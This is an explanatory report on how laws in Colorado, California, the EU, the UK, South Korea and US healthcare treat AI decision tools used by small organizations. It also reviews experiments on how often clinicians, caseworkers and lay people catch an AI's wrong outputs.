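The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date.

The law covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about housing, jobs, healthcare, public benefits and a few other matters. Ranking people is one of the kinds of influence it lists. If the housing charity were in Colorado and leased homes to its applicants, its scoring tool would almost certainly count, and the charity would have to:

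- post a clear notice that it uses the tool, where applicants will see it;
- write to each applicant within 30 days of an adverse decision, describing the decision, the tool's role in it and the applicant's rights;
- on request, explain how to correct wrong personal data and offer "meaningful human review", as far as that is "commercially reasonable";
- keep records for at least three years.

The letters may be the most work. The charity has far more applicants than homes, so most applicants will presumably get an adverse decision. A template would cover much of the text, but somebody has to understand the tool's role well enough to describe it. In draft rules from August, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed that a deployer would be breaking the law if it could not explain how a tool influenced a decision. The charity would depend on its vendor for this explanation, and the law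 requires vendors to provide documentation that a deployer can reasonably understand.

The definition of meaningful human review requires a reviewer to have authority to change the decision, be trained for the review, consider the available relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the tool's intended use and limitations, the kinds of data it takes in and the main factors behind the output. A caseworker with the applicant's file and a decent manual from the vendor could meet this standard without knowing how to build or test a model.

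The August draft added a requirement that, whenever feasible, the reviewer be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. This is awkward for small organizations. If the charity's director makes the final decisions, no one on staff qualifies, because everyone else is a subordinate. The charity would probably have been excused, since the requirement applied only "whenever feasible." It could also have asked a board member or the director of a neighboring charity, since the law only requires the deployer to designate the reviewer.

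The draft also listed factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the deployer's size and capacity, the cost, the availability of qualified reviewers, and the severity and reversibility of the harm. The charity's size could therefore count in its favor, but the potential harm might count against it. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the draft included a presumption in favor of review where someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Housing is surely a basic need, but an applicant who can apply again next month may not have suffered an irreversible denial.

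*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter post about hiring, reports that the attorney general adopted final rules on November 19. Under the rule Staney quotes, a score or ranking is presumed to have influenced a decision if the deployer looked at it before or while deciding. The deployer can rebut this presumption with evidence about what else the reviewer considered, how much time the reviewer had and whether the reviewer could disagree.

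Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, had objected to an October version of this presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing that it confuses correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds, which weakens the incentive to have a reviewer. This is a fair criticism, but without a presumption deployers could say that they had ignored the score, and an applicant would struggle to prove otherwise. The housing charity would gain little from either version because its caseworkers start at the top of the tool's list.

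A charity that makes an honest effort to comply probably faces little risk of enforcement at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's notice and review duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give deployers 60 days to fix any fixable violation, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw quotes a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but complains that it is not binding. The legislature also budgeted for only 0.4 of a full-time position to implement the law in its first fiscal year. This limited enforcement gives applicants less protection. They cannot sue under this law if the charity never notifies them, although they can still sue under existing discrimination law.

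### The clinic and the chatbot in Colorado

Most of the Colorado law does not apply to healthcare providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA covers nearly every clinic that bills insurers electronically. The two-doctor clinic would still have to tell patients in a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and it could put this in its existing privacy paperwork. It would have to disclose more if it used AI to decide who gets discounted care. If it used AI to choose between applicants for the receptionist's job, it would have the same duties as any other employer.

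This exemption depends on sector, not size, so a hospital chain gets it too. It makes some sense because other laws already regulate clinics, but those laws mostly concern privacy, medical devices and discrimination. If the triage tool ranks a patient's message too low, they do not give the patient a right to have a person review that decision.

The advocacy group's chatbot is probably also outside the law. The law excludes tools that answer questions in ordinary language if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use, so the group would need to check that such a policy exists. A second law, also starting in January 2027, might still apply to the chatbot. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, that law requires operators of conversational AI to disclose that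 users are talking to a machine, estimate users' ages and file an annual report. Operators also may not present the chatbot's answers as equivalent to the services of a licensed professional, such as an immigration lawyer.

### "Reasonable efforts" in US healthcare

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, so it covers most clinics that treat Medicare or Medicaid patients. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the term includes any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, such as one that assesses a patient's health or recommends care. The term does not cover tools for scheduling, medical coding or staffing.

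AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the rule, which prohibits a clinic from discriminating through its use of these tools. The clinic also has an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each tool it identifies. The last two duties have applied since May 2025. HHS has since revisited other parts of its rules, but CustomsMobile, a mirror of the federal regulations, showed this wording unchanged in February 2026.

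Some commenters asked HHS to exempt small providers. HHS refused, but it said that an organization's size and resources would affect what counts as reasonable, according to Epstein Becker Green's *HHS Extends the Antidiscrimination Provisions of the Affordable Care Act*. HHS also declined to require any specific steps. It judges complaints case by case, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains, and may consider:

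- the organization's size and resources;
- whether it used the tool as the vendor intended or customized it;
- whether the vendor had told it about a potential for discrimination;
- whether it has a process for evaluating its tools, which can be as simple as asking the vendor, reading medical journals or reviewing complaints.

A two-doctor clinic that treats Medicaid patients and uses the triage tool on their messages can do most of this. One doctor could list every tool that influences care, email each vendor to ask which patient characteristics its tool uses, and file the answers. Federal rules already require some record-software vendors to disclose this kind of information. If the triage tool takes age into account, the nurse could reread messages from patients over 75 that the tool marked as routine. That would take a few hours a month and no technical expertise.

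What the clinic should do is less clear if the vendor's answer is unhelpful. The duty to identify tools by their inputs is hard to apply to a language model that reads whole messages. Unlike a conventional risk score, the model has no list of inputs that shows whether it uses age, though it can pick up a patient's age, sex or nationality from the text. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but the clinic would probably need to compare results across groups of patients to find a problem.

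The same regulations do exempt small organizations from some administrative requirements. Only organizations with 15 or more employees must appoint a Section 1557 coordinator and adopt a written grievance procedure. HHS still requires smaller clinics to try to protect patients. This seems sensible, since a clinic with four staff doesn't need a coordinator to know who handles complaints.

### California's test of human involvement

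California's rules on automated decisions, which also bind businesses starting January 1, 2027, apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The rules do not cover a decision if a qualified person is involved in it. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, that person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision.

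None of the three example organizations would have to follow these rules. The rules implement a privacy law that covers for-profit businesses, so the charity and the advocacy group are exempt unless a covered business controls them. Even a for-profit clinic would be covered only if it earned over about $28 million a year, handled the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or made more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. In practice, California's exemption for small organizations is much broader than Colorado's ever was.

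The test is still a useful model because it is short and does not mention technical qualifications. The National Law Review predicts that relatively senior people will do the reviewing. In a charity of 12 people, they may be caseworkers themselves.

Unless a business has a qualified reviewer for a decision, it must give people notice before using the tool, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out or appeal. This exemption gives businesses a strong incentive to appoint a reviewer, and an equally strong incentive to claim that the reviewer analyzed a score after only glancing at it.

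In Colorado, by contrast, having a person review a score does not exempt the decision from the law, and may even trigger the presumption that the score mattered.

| | Colorado: "meaningful human review" | California: "human involvement" |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes place | After an adverse decision, if the person asks | Before the decision |
| Knowledge | Training, and enough information to understand the tool's limits and main factors | How to interpret and use the output |
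| Evidence to consider | Relevant primary evidence that is available | The output and any other relevant information |
| Authority | To approve, modify or override | To make or change the decision |
| What the deployer gains | It fulfills one of its duties | The rules no longer cover the decision |

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, uses a similar test but covers organizations of every size, including charities. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organization can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The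 conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data.

Token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the organization that receives the score relies on it heavily.

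This is a problem for the housing charity, though its caseworkers would probably say that they make every decision themselves. They start at the top of the ranked list and carefully weigh each applicant's score against the evidence in the file until they run out of homes. Nobody reads the remaining files, so the score alone determines the outcome for those applicants. The better the caseworkers are at reviewing files, the easier this is to overlook, because all the decisions they remember making were careful.

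The charity could have someone read every file, at least briefly, before it acts on the ranking, but this would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Relying on consent is unattractive because applicants who urgently need a home are hardly free to refuse, and many applications mention an illness or disability. The charity might do better to use the tool only to flag urgent cases for caseworkers to read early, and have people decide the order of the list.

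The clinic is in a better position because a doctor corrects and signs each draft note, and the nurse eventually reads every message. The main risk is that a message the tool marks as routine waits over a weekend before anyone checks it. Reading every message within a few hours would largely solve this.

### The United Kingdom after 2025

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on these decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organization must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. The Act does not list what a reviewer must know, but ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

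UK organizations can now make significant decisions without a human in many more situations, as long as they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. But the older, stricter conditions still largely apply to health data and other sensitive information, so a clinic, or a small charity whose application form asks about disabilities, would in most cases need real human involvement in the decision, not just a caseworker available for complaints.

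Allowing complaints instead of prior review also moves work from the charity to the applicants. An applicant who reads English well and has a support worker may contest a low ranking, but someone sleeping in a car with no fixed address for letters probably won't.

### South Korea's duties on business operators

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, mostly avoids the problem by putting its duties on "AI business operators", the organizations that develop AI or offer products or services built on it. Operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes some uses in healthcare and hiring, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep documentation. The Act treats someone who merely receives an AI product or service as a user, and users do not have these duties.

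A clinic that buys a triage tool for its own work would therefore most likely be a user, as would the housing charity. The advocacy group's status is less certain. Because it offers a chatbot to the public, it could be an operator and have to tell visitors they are dealing with generative AI. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

This arrangement gives the technical work to the organizations most able to do it. However, a vendor in Seoul cannot see that a clinic's nurse has stopped reading the messages marked as routine, and these duties do not require the clinic to notice.

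### Comparing exemptions, scaled duties and definitions

An exemption based on headcount is the easiest rule for a small organization to follow, because a charity's director already knows whether it has fewer than 50 employees. But the exemption also removes a protection from the charity's applicants. A family that loses a home because of a bad score is harmed just as much whether the organization has 12 employees or 1,200. Headcount is also a poor measure of expertise, since a software company with 40 employees would qualify for Colorado's old exemption and a home-care agency with 60 would not.

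The best argument for exemptions is that a duty doesn't protect anyone if organizations can't carry it out. A charity that is required to write a yearly impact assessment but doesn't know how will probably just put its name on a template. Colorado's partial exemption of 2024 took account of this and was better than a blanket exemption.

A scaled duty keeps some protection for everyone but leaves the standard uncertain. The doctors who list their tools and email their vendors have probably made reasonable efforts under Section 1557, but they cannot be sure until somebody complains. A large hospital can pay a lawyer to estimate what a regulator will accept, while a small clinic may do too little or give up a useful tool out of caution. HHS could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing an example of what counts as reasonable efforts for a clinic with no IT staff. The duty should also scale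 with potential harm, as it did in Colorado's August draft, because otherwise the people with the most at stake get less protection when the organization serving them is poor.

Definitions of human involvement are clearer, and they mostly require things a small organization already has. But they describe the reviewer and the procedure and do not measure the result. The caseworkers could meet every part of California's test and still accept a wrong score, or miss that the tool gives people who apply in Spanish scores that are too low. Of the rules above that bind deployers, only Section 1557 comes close to requiring a small organization to look for such a pattern.

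## Whether non-specialists notice when an AI output is wrong

Researchers have tested how often people, from used-car buyers to radiologists, accept an AI's wrong outputs. Checking an AI's output can make the final decision worse as well as better, so a little arithmetic helps in interpreting the results.

### The accuracy of a person and an AI together

Suppose a tool chooses between two answers, such as "urgent" and "routine", and a person accepts or overrides each choice. Three numbers determine how often the final decision is right:

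- *a* is the share of the tool's outputs that are correct.
- *c* is the share of correct outputs that the person accepts.
- *w* is the share of wrong outputs that the person overrides.

The final decision is right if the tool was correct and the person accepted its output, which happens in *a* × *c* of cases. It is also right if the tool was wrong and the person overrode it, which happens in (1 − *a*) × *w* of cases, because rejecting the wrong one of two answers leaves the right one. Therefore:

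accuracy of the pair = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Overreliance, the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts, is 1 − *w*.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 participants who had experience buying or evaluating used cars but did not sell them for a living. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each participant judged whether the cars in 16 listings were reasonably priced or overpriced, with a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1 on the screen. The researchers picked the listings so that the model agreed with three car experts 75% of the time.

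The model's verdicts were correct 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted every one would have been 75% accurate. Participants who saw only the model's overall verdict accepted 67.8% of the correct verdicts and overrode 43.8% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 62% (0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438). Others also saw separate verdicts based on photographs of the car and on its technical details, each with an explanation. They accepted 77.4% of the correct verdicts and overrode 35.4% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 67%.

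The fuller display raised accuracy because participants agreed with the model more often, whether or not it was right. They did not get better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Across the whole experiment, participants overrode 30.5% of verdicts, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### When an overseer improves on the tool

An overseer makes the pair more accurate than the tool alone if (1 − *a*) × *w* is greater than *a* × (1 − *c*). In other words, the person has to fix more wrong outputs than they spoil correct ones. Rearranging gives a simple test:

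*w* ÷ (1 − *c*) must be greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

The left side is how many times more likely the person is to override a wrong output than a correct one. With a tool that is right 75% of the time, this ratio has to be above 3. For the car buyers, it was about 1.4 with the plain display and 1.6 with the fuller one.

The test gets much harder to pass as tools improve:

| Accuracy of the tool | Ratio the overseer must exceed | Correct outputs that an overseer who catches half the errors can afford to reject |
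|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 75% | 3 | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |

The overseer's task is even harder when there are more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. The second term of the formula then becomes (1 − *a*) × *w* × *r*, where *r* is the chance that the replacement is right.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, even when some are worse than others. Suppose a clinic's triage tool wrongly marks 10 of 1,000 messages as routine. The nurse catches five of them but also moves up 40 messages that could have waited. Together, the nurse and the tool make 35 more errors than the tool alone. But most doctors would gladly accept 40 unnecessarily early replies so that five more patients get help in time.

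An organization may also care more about whether a person using an AI tool does better than a person working alone, since its staff would usually go back to working alone if it dropped the tool. A person using the tool can be less accurate than the AI by itself and still be much more accurate than a person working without it.

### Experiments with clinicians

In a 2023 experiment on automation bias in medicine, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists at every level of experience rated 80% to 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was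 wrong, the least experienced got only 19.8% right, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten UK breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had not flagged. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A "routine" label from the triage tool works in the same way, because it signals to the nurse that there is nothing to look for.

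Primary care doctors resemble the clinic's staff more than radiologists do. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 doctors and medical students in Sweden 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind it. They then repeated the task with suggestions from an invented AI that was right on 18 of the 21 photographs.

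The AI's suggestions raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%, although accepting all of them would have given 86%. On the three pictures where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. It fell from 35% to 17% among students and from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience. Participants had initially diagnosed these three pictures correctly 322 times, and in 174 of those cases they abandoned the right answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. Three pictures are a small sample, and everyone took the test without AI first, so practice or fatigue may have slightly affected the results.

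Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed anything abnormal. They used a real AI model that had done well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. When the AI was wrong, its feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Students also changed their minds more often. But each participant saw only three examinations, many of them on a phone, and the differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant.

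In an experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients and accepted or rejected an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones.

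Participants in this experiment reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. A nurse may feel uneasy about an output and accept it anyway. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so participants may have caught slightly fewer errors than reported.

Checking helped a great deal here because the AI was so often wrong. Only 10 of its 21 recommendations were correct, so participants would have been right 48% of the time if they had accepted them all. They actually made the right decision 66% of the time. But a right decision could just mean rejecting bad advice, which is easier than diagnosing the patient.

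### Tutors and lay people

Experts can also be too ready to reject an AI's advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. The AI was right 80% of the time. When participants saw only its verdict, the tutors overrode 34% of its errors and the lay people 24.5%. But the tutors also rejected 20.6% of its correct verdicts, compared with 13.4% for the lay people. Overall, the tutors were right 70.3% of the time and the lay people 74.2%.

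People who accepted the AI's wrong verdicts would probably have made most of the same errors without it. The tutors got 52% of those difficult items wrong without AI and 66% wrong with the AI's wrong verdict. For the lay people, the figures were 54% and 76%. The AI therefore added 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to the lay people's.

The formula also gives the tool accuracy at which a person's checks neither help nor harm, *w* ÷ (*w* + 1 − *c*). Above this break-even point, the person's overrides lower the accuracy of the pair.

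| Who checked the AI | AI accuracy | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs overridden | Accuracy of the pair | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car buyers, plain display (Mishra and colleagues) | 75% | 68% | 44% | 62% | 58% |
| Car buyers, fuller display (Mishra and colleagues) | 75% | 77% | 35% | 67% | 61% |
| Tutors (Chen and colleagues) | 80% | 79% | 34% | 70% | 62% |
| Lay people (Chen and colleagues) | 80% | 87% | 25% | 74% | 65% |
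| Student radiographers (Rainey and colleagues) | 57% | 57% | 49% | 54% | 54% |
| Qualified radiographers (Rainey and colleagues) | 57% | 65% | 64% | 65% | 65% |
| Nurses and physicians (Choudhury and colleagues) | 48% | 84% | 50% | 66% | 75% |

The break-even points are rough, because people would probably override a better tool less often, but none is much above 75%. If these groups had overridden a 90% accurate tool at the same rates, every group's final decisions would have been less accurate than the tool alone. This fits a larger body of work cited by Mishra and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

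### Caseworkers and a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested the people who most resemble the housing charity's staff, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit outreach organizations in Los Angeles. The researchers asked each of them to answer 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food assistance program, without looking anything up. A control group of 31 worked without the chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

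On average, caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own and 70% with a chatbot's suggestions. Even those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, scored 8 percentage points higher than the control group.

Wrong suggestions from the chatbot made caseworkers less accurate. On the questions where the researchers tested wrong suggestions, the control group was right 38% of the time, and seeing a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to about 30% because caseworkers accepted wrong suggestions on questions they mostly knew how to answer.

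These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to help caseworkers. On easy questions, caseworkers were right about 85% of the time with a correct suggestion, 30% with a wrong one and 75% with none, so the chatbot would need to be right at least 81% of the time to improve on a caseworker working alone. On hard questions, where caseworkers knew little to begin with, about 17% would be enough. The first estimate is imprecise because it depends on only four questions. But it makes sense that caseworkers would gain most from using a chatbot on rules they don't know and risk most from using it on rules they do.

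The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between the chatbot's perceived accuracy and its actual accuracy. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not depend significantly on its quality. As a result, they underused the best chatbots. Even with a perfect chatbot, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

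### Hiring staff and an AI that discriminates

Checking single outputs is even less likely to reveal a fault that shows only across many cases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they would pay money back. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

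Some professionals decided alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who worked without AI tended to favor women, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

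Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behavior as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI still changed who got the jobs and loans, because a weak influence adds up if it pushes many decisions in the same direction.

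For the housing charity, this suggests that an on-screen warning about biased scores would do little to protect applicants who write in Spanish. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the research, recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

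### Which kind of expertise protects

Domain knowledge seems to help, but a job title is a poor measure of it. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists and doctors were right more often than their junior colleagues. The tutors in Chen's experiment were no better than lay people at judging praise without the AI, perhaps because everyone had just taken the same short lesson on praise. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy.

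Much of the protection probably comes from being able to reach the right answer without the AI. On the pictures that the AI got wrong in the Swedish experiment, the most experienced doctors were much more accurate than the students without the AI and about twice as accurate with it. They also seem to have resisted bad advice somewhat better, since their accuracy fell by about a third and the students' by about half. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced participants more often.

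There is much less evidence on technical expertise, because none of these experiments compared engineers with nurses or caseworkers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, comes closest because it measured chatbot literacy, or how well people understand chatbots. Participants with higher chatbot literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and literacy made no significant difference when the chatbot was right. However, an ordinary user can have chatbot literacy without being able to build or test a model. Literacy also does not guarantee that people will catch errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately after seeing erroneous advice.

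Technical expertise is probably of limited use for checking single outputs. An engineer knows that an image classifier makes mistakes, and perhaps which kinds of images it often gets wrong. But to know that it has misclassified a particular image of an eardrum, the engineer would have to be able to recognize an infected ear. Part of the difficulty may also be unrelated to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

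In most of these experiments, participants also judged the same photograph, question or listing as the AI and could not find out anything else. Staff at small organizations often have evidence that the tool lacks. A doctor who corrects a draft note was in the room and remembers which drug the patient mentioned, and a caseworker can phone the landlord to check. They may therefore catch errors that participants in an experiment could not.

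### How far laboratory error rates carry over to practice

Sánchez warns against applying the mammogram figures to everyday screening. The AI was simulated, 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, which is far more than a tool in clinical use would produce, and the readings affected no patients. People may well take more care when a real patient could be harmed.

People could become less careful when errors are rare. A nurse who has seen 200 correct "routine" labels in a row has little reason to read the next message closely. Experiments also tend to give participants a fairly quiet task. In the caseworker experiment, nearly 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check even though they had no clients waiting. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because distraction is a normal part of the job.

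Studies of AI in actual use are more encouraging, though they measure something different. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported screening cut the reading workload by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Specialists can do well with a good tool, but the trial does not show how often they noticed its mistakes.

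*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best field evidence from social services. In one US county, teams of about five child protection workers decide each morning which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random subset of the 4,681 cases studied, the teams could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which estimated the risk that the child would later enter foster care and which they were free to ignore. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

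The workers did not simply follow the scores. Their notes suggest that the tool let them concentrate on things it did not measure, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. These workers had information that the algorithm lacked, understood what went into the score and discussed each case as a group. The housing charity's caseworkers could also have information that their tool lacks, and perhaps understand what goes into its output, but a charity with 12 staff can't put five people on every application.

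In a broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) also classed most results as favorable (121 of 140 studies). They caution that this count is not an estimate of how well such collaboration works, because the studies measured very different things, many took place in controlled settings and relatively few looked at patient outcomes.

These findings are consistent with the laboratory experiments. The AI's errors misled the Swedish doctors, but they still became more accurate overall because the AI was right on most of the pictures. A tool can therefore improve an organization's average results even if staff miss many of its mistakes. That is good for most patients and applicants, but those whose cases the tool gets wrong can be worse off than if the organization had never bought it.

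### Ben Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws should not depend on this kind of checking. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that they cannot. Second, the policies make faulty or controversial tools look legitimate. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to reject, on the assumption that a person will catch its errors, and both the vendor and the agency can avoid accountability when something goes wrong.

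Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process.

The experiments considerably support Green's first claim, at least for people who judge single outputs from the same evidence as the AI. The child protection trial is the strongest counterexample. But he could reasonably answer that the trial did what he asks for, since researchers tested whether people and the algorithm worked well together instead of assuming they did.

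Another reply is that even weak oversight can be worth having, since an overseer who catches a third of a tool's errors and rarely spoils a correct output is better than none. This is right if the organization would have used the tool anyway. But if it bought the tool only because a person would be checking it, the two thirds of errors that get through are partly a result of the oversight policy. Green's second claim therefore depends on what organizations would do without such policies, which experiments on reliance can't measure.

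People also contribute to these decisions in ways that accuracy does not measure. An applicant can explain their situation to a caseworker, who can apologize, make an exception or take the blame. Green's argument is compatible with valuing this contact, but it implies that an organization should not present a sympathetic caseworker as proof that its scores are reliable.

Green's criticism applies less to the EU AI Act than to a law that requires only a human reviewer, because the Act also makes vendors test high-risk systems and manage their risks. However, the Act does not make a deployer show that its own overseers catch errors, evidence he considers essential.

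His remedy would be difficult for small organizations. A government agency can commission a study and hold a public consultation, but the housing charity cannot. If it had to produce evidence about its own caseworkers before buying a scoring tool, it would probably do without the tool or rely on a vendor's study. A funder or regulator could run one good experiment on behalf of many charities. Gosciak and colleagues in effect did this for caseworkers with a chatbot.

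### When the AI is better than its overseer

The opposite problem arises when a tool is much more accurate than the person checking it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compared Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

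Suppose one of these physicians oversees the system on the hard cases. If there were only two possible diagnoses, the physician would have to be about five times as likely to override a wong diagnosis as a correct one to avoid making the results worse. The ratio has to be higher when there are many possible diagnoses, because the physician may replace one wrong diagnosis with another. Even if the physician found the right diagnosis 36% of the time after rejecting a wrong one, which is optimistic for cases the system got wrong, the ratio would have to be nearly 14. The highest ratio for any group in the table above is about 3.

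Physicians may also fail to benefit from a better tool when they are free to consult it. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access didn't help the physicians more. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

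The clinic's doctors may still have good reason to override the tool. A tool can be better on average but worse for a particular group of patients, and a doctor who has examined a patient knows things that a simulated case leaves out. A sensible rule would be to override the tool when it has misread a fact or could not have known something important, and to be much more reluctant when the overseer just has a different opinion. For example, the nurse would move a message up the queue if the patient has just phoned to say the pain is worse. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly suggest exploring ways to base overrides on factors that only humans can judge.

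This rule is compatible with Colorado's requirement that a reviewer not default to the system's output, because the reviewer still has to examine the evidence in each case. But the law makes no allowance for reviewers who correctly defer to a better tool. Under its definition, a reviewer who agrees with the tool 98% of the time may look negligent even if the tool is right 98% of the time.

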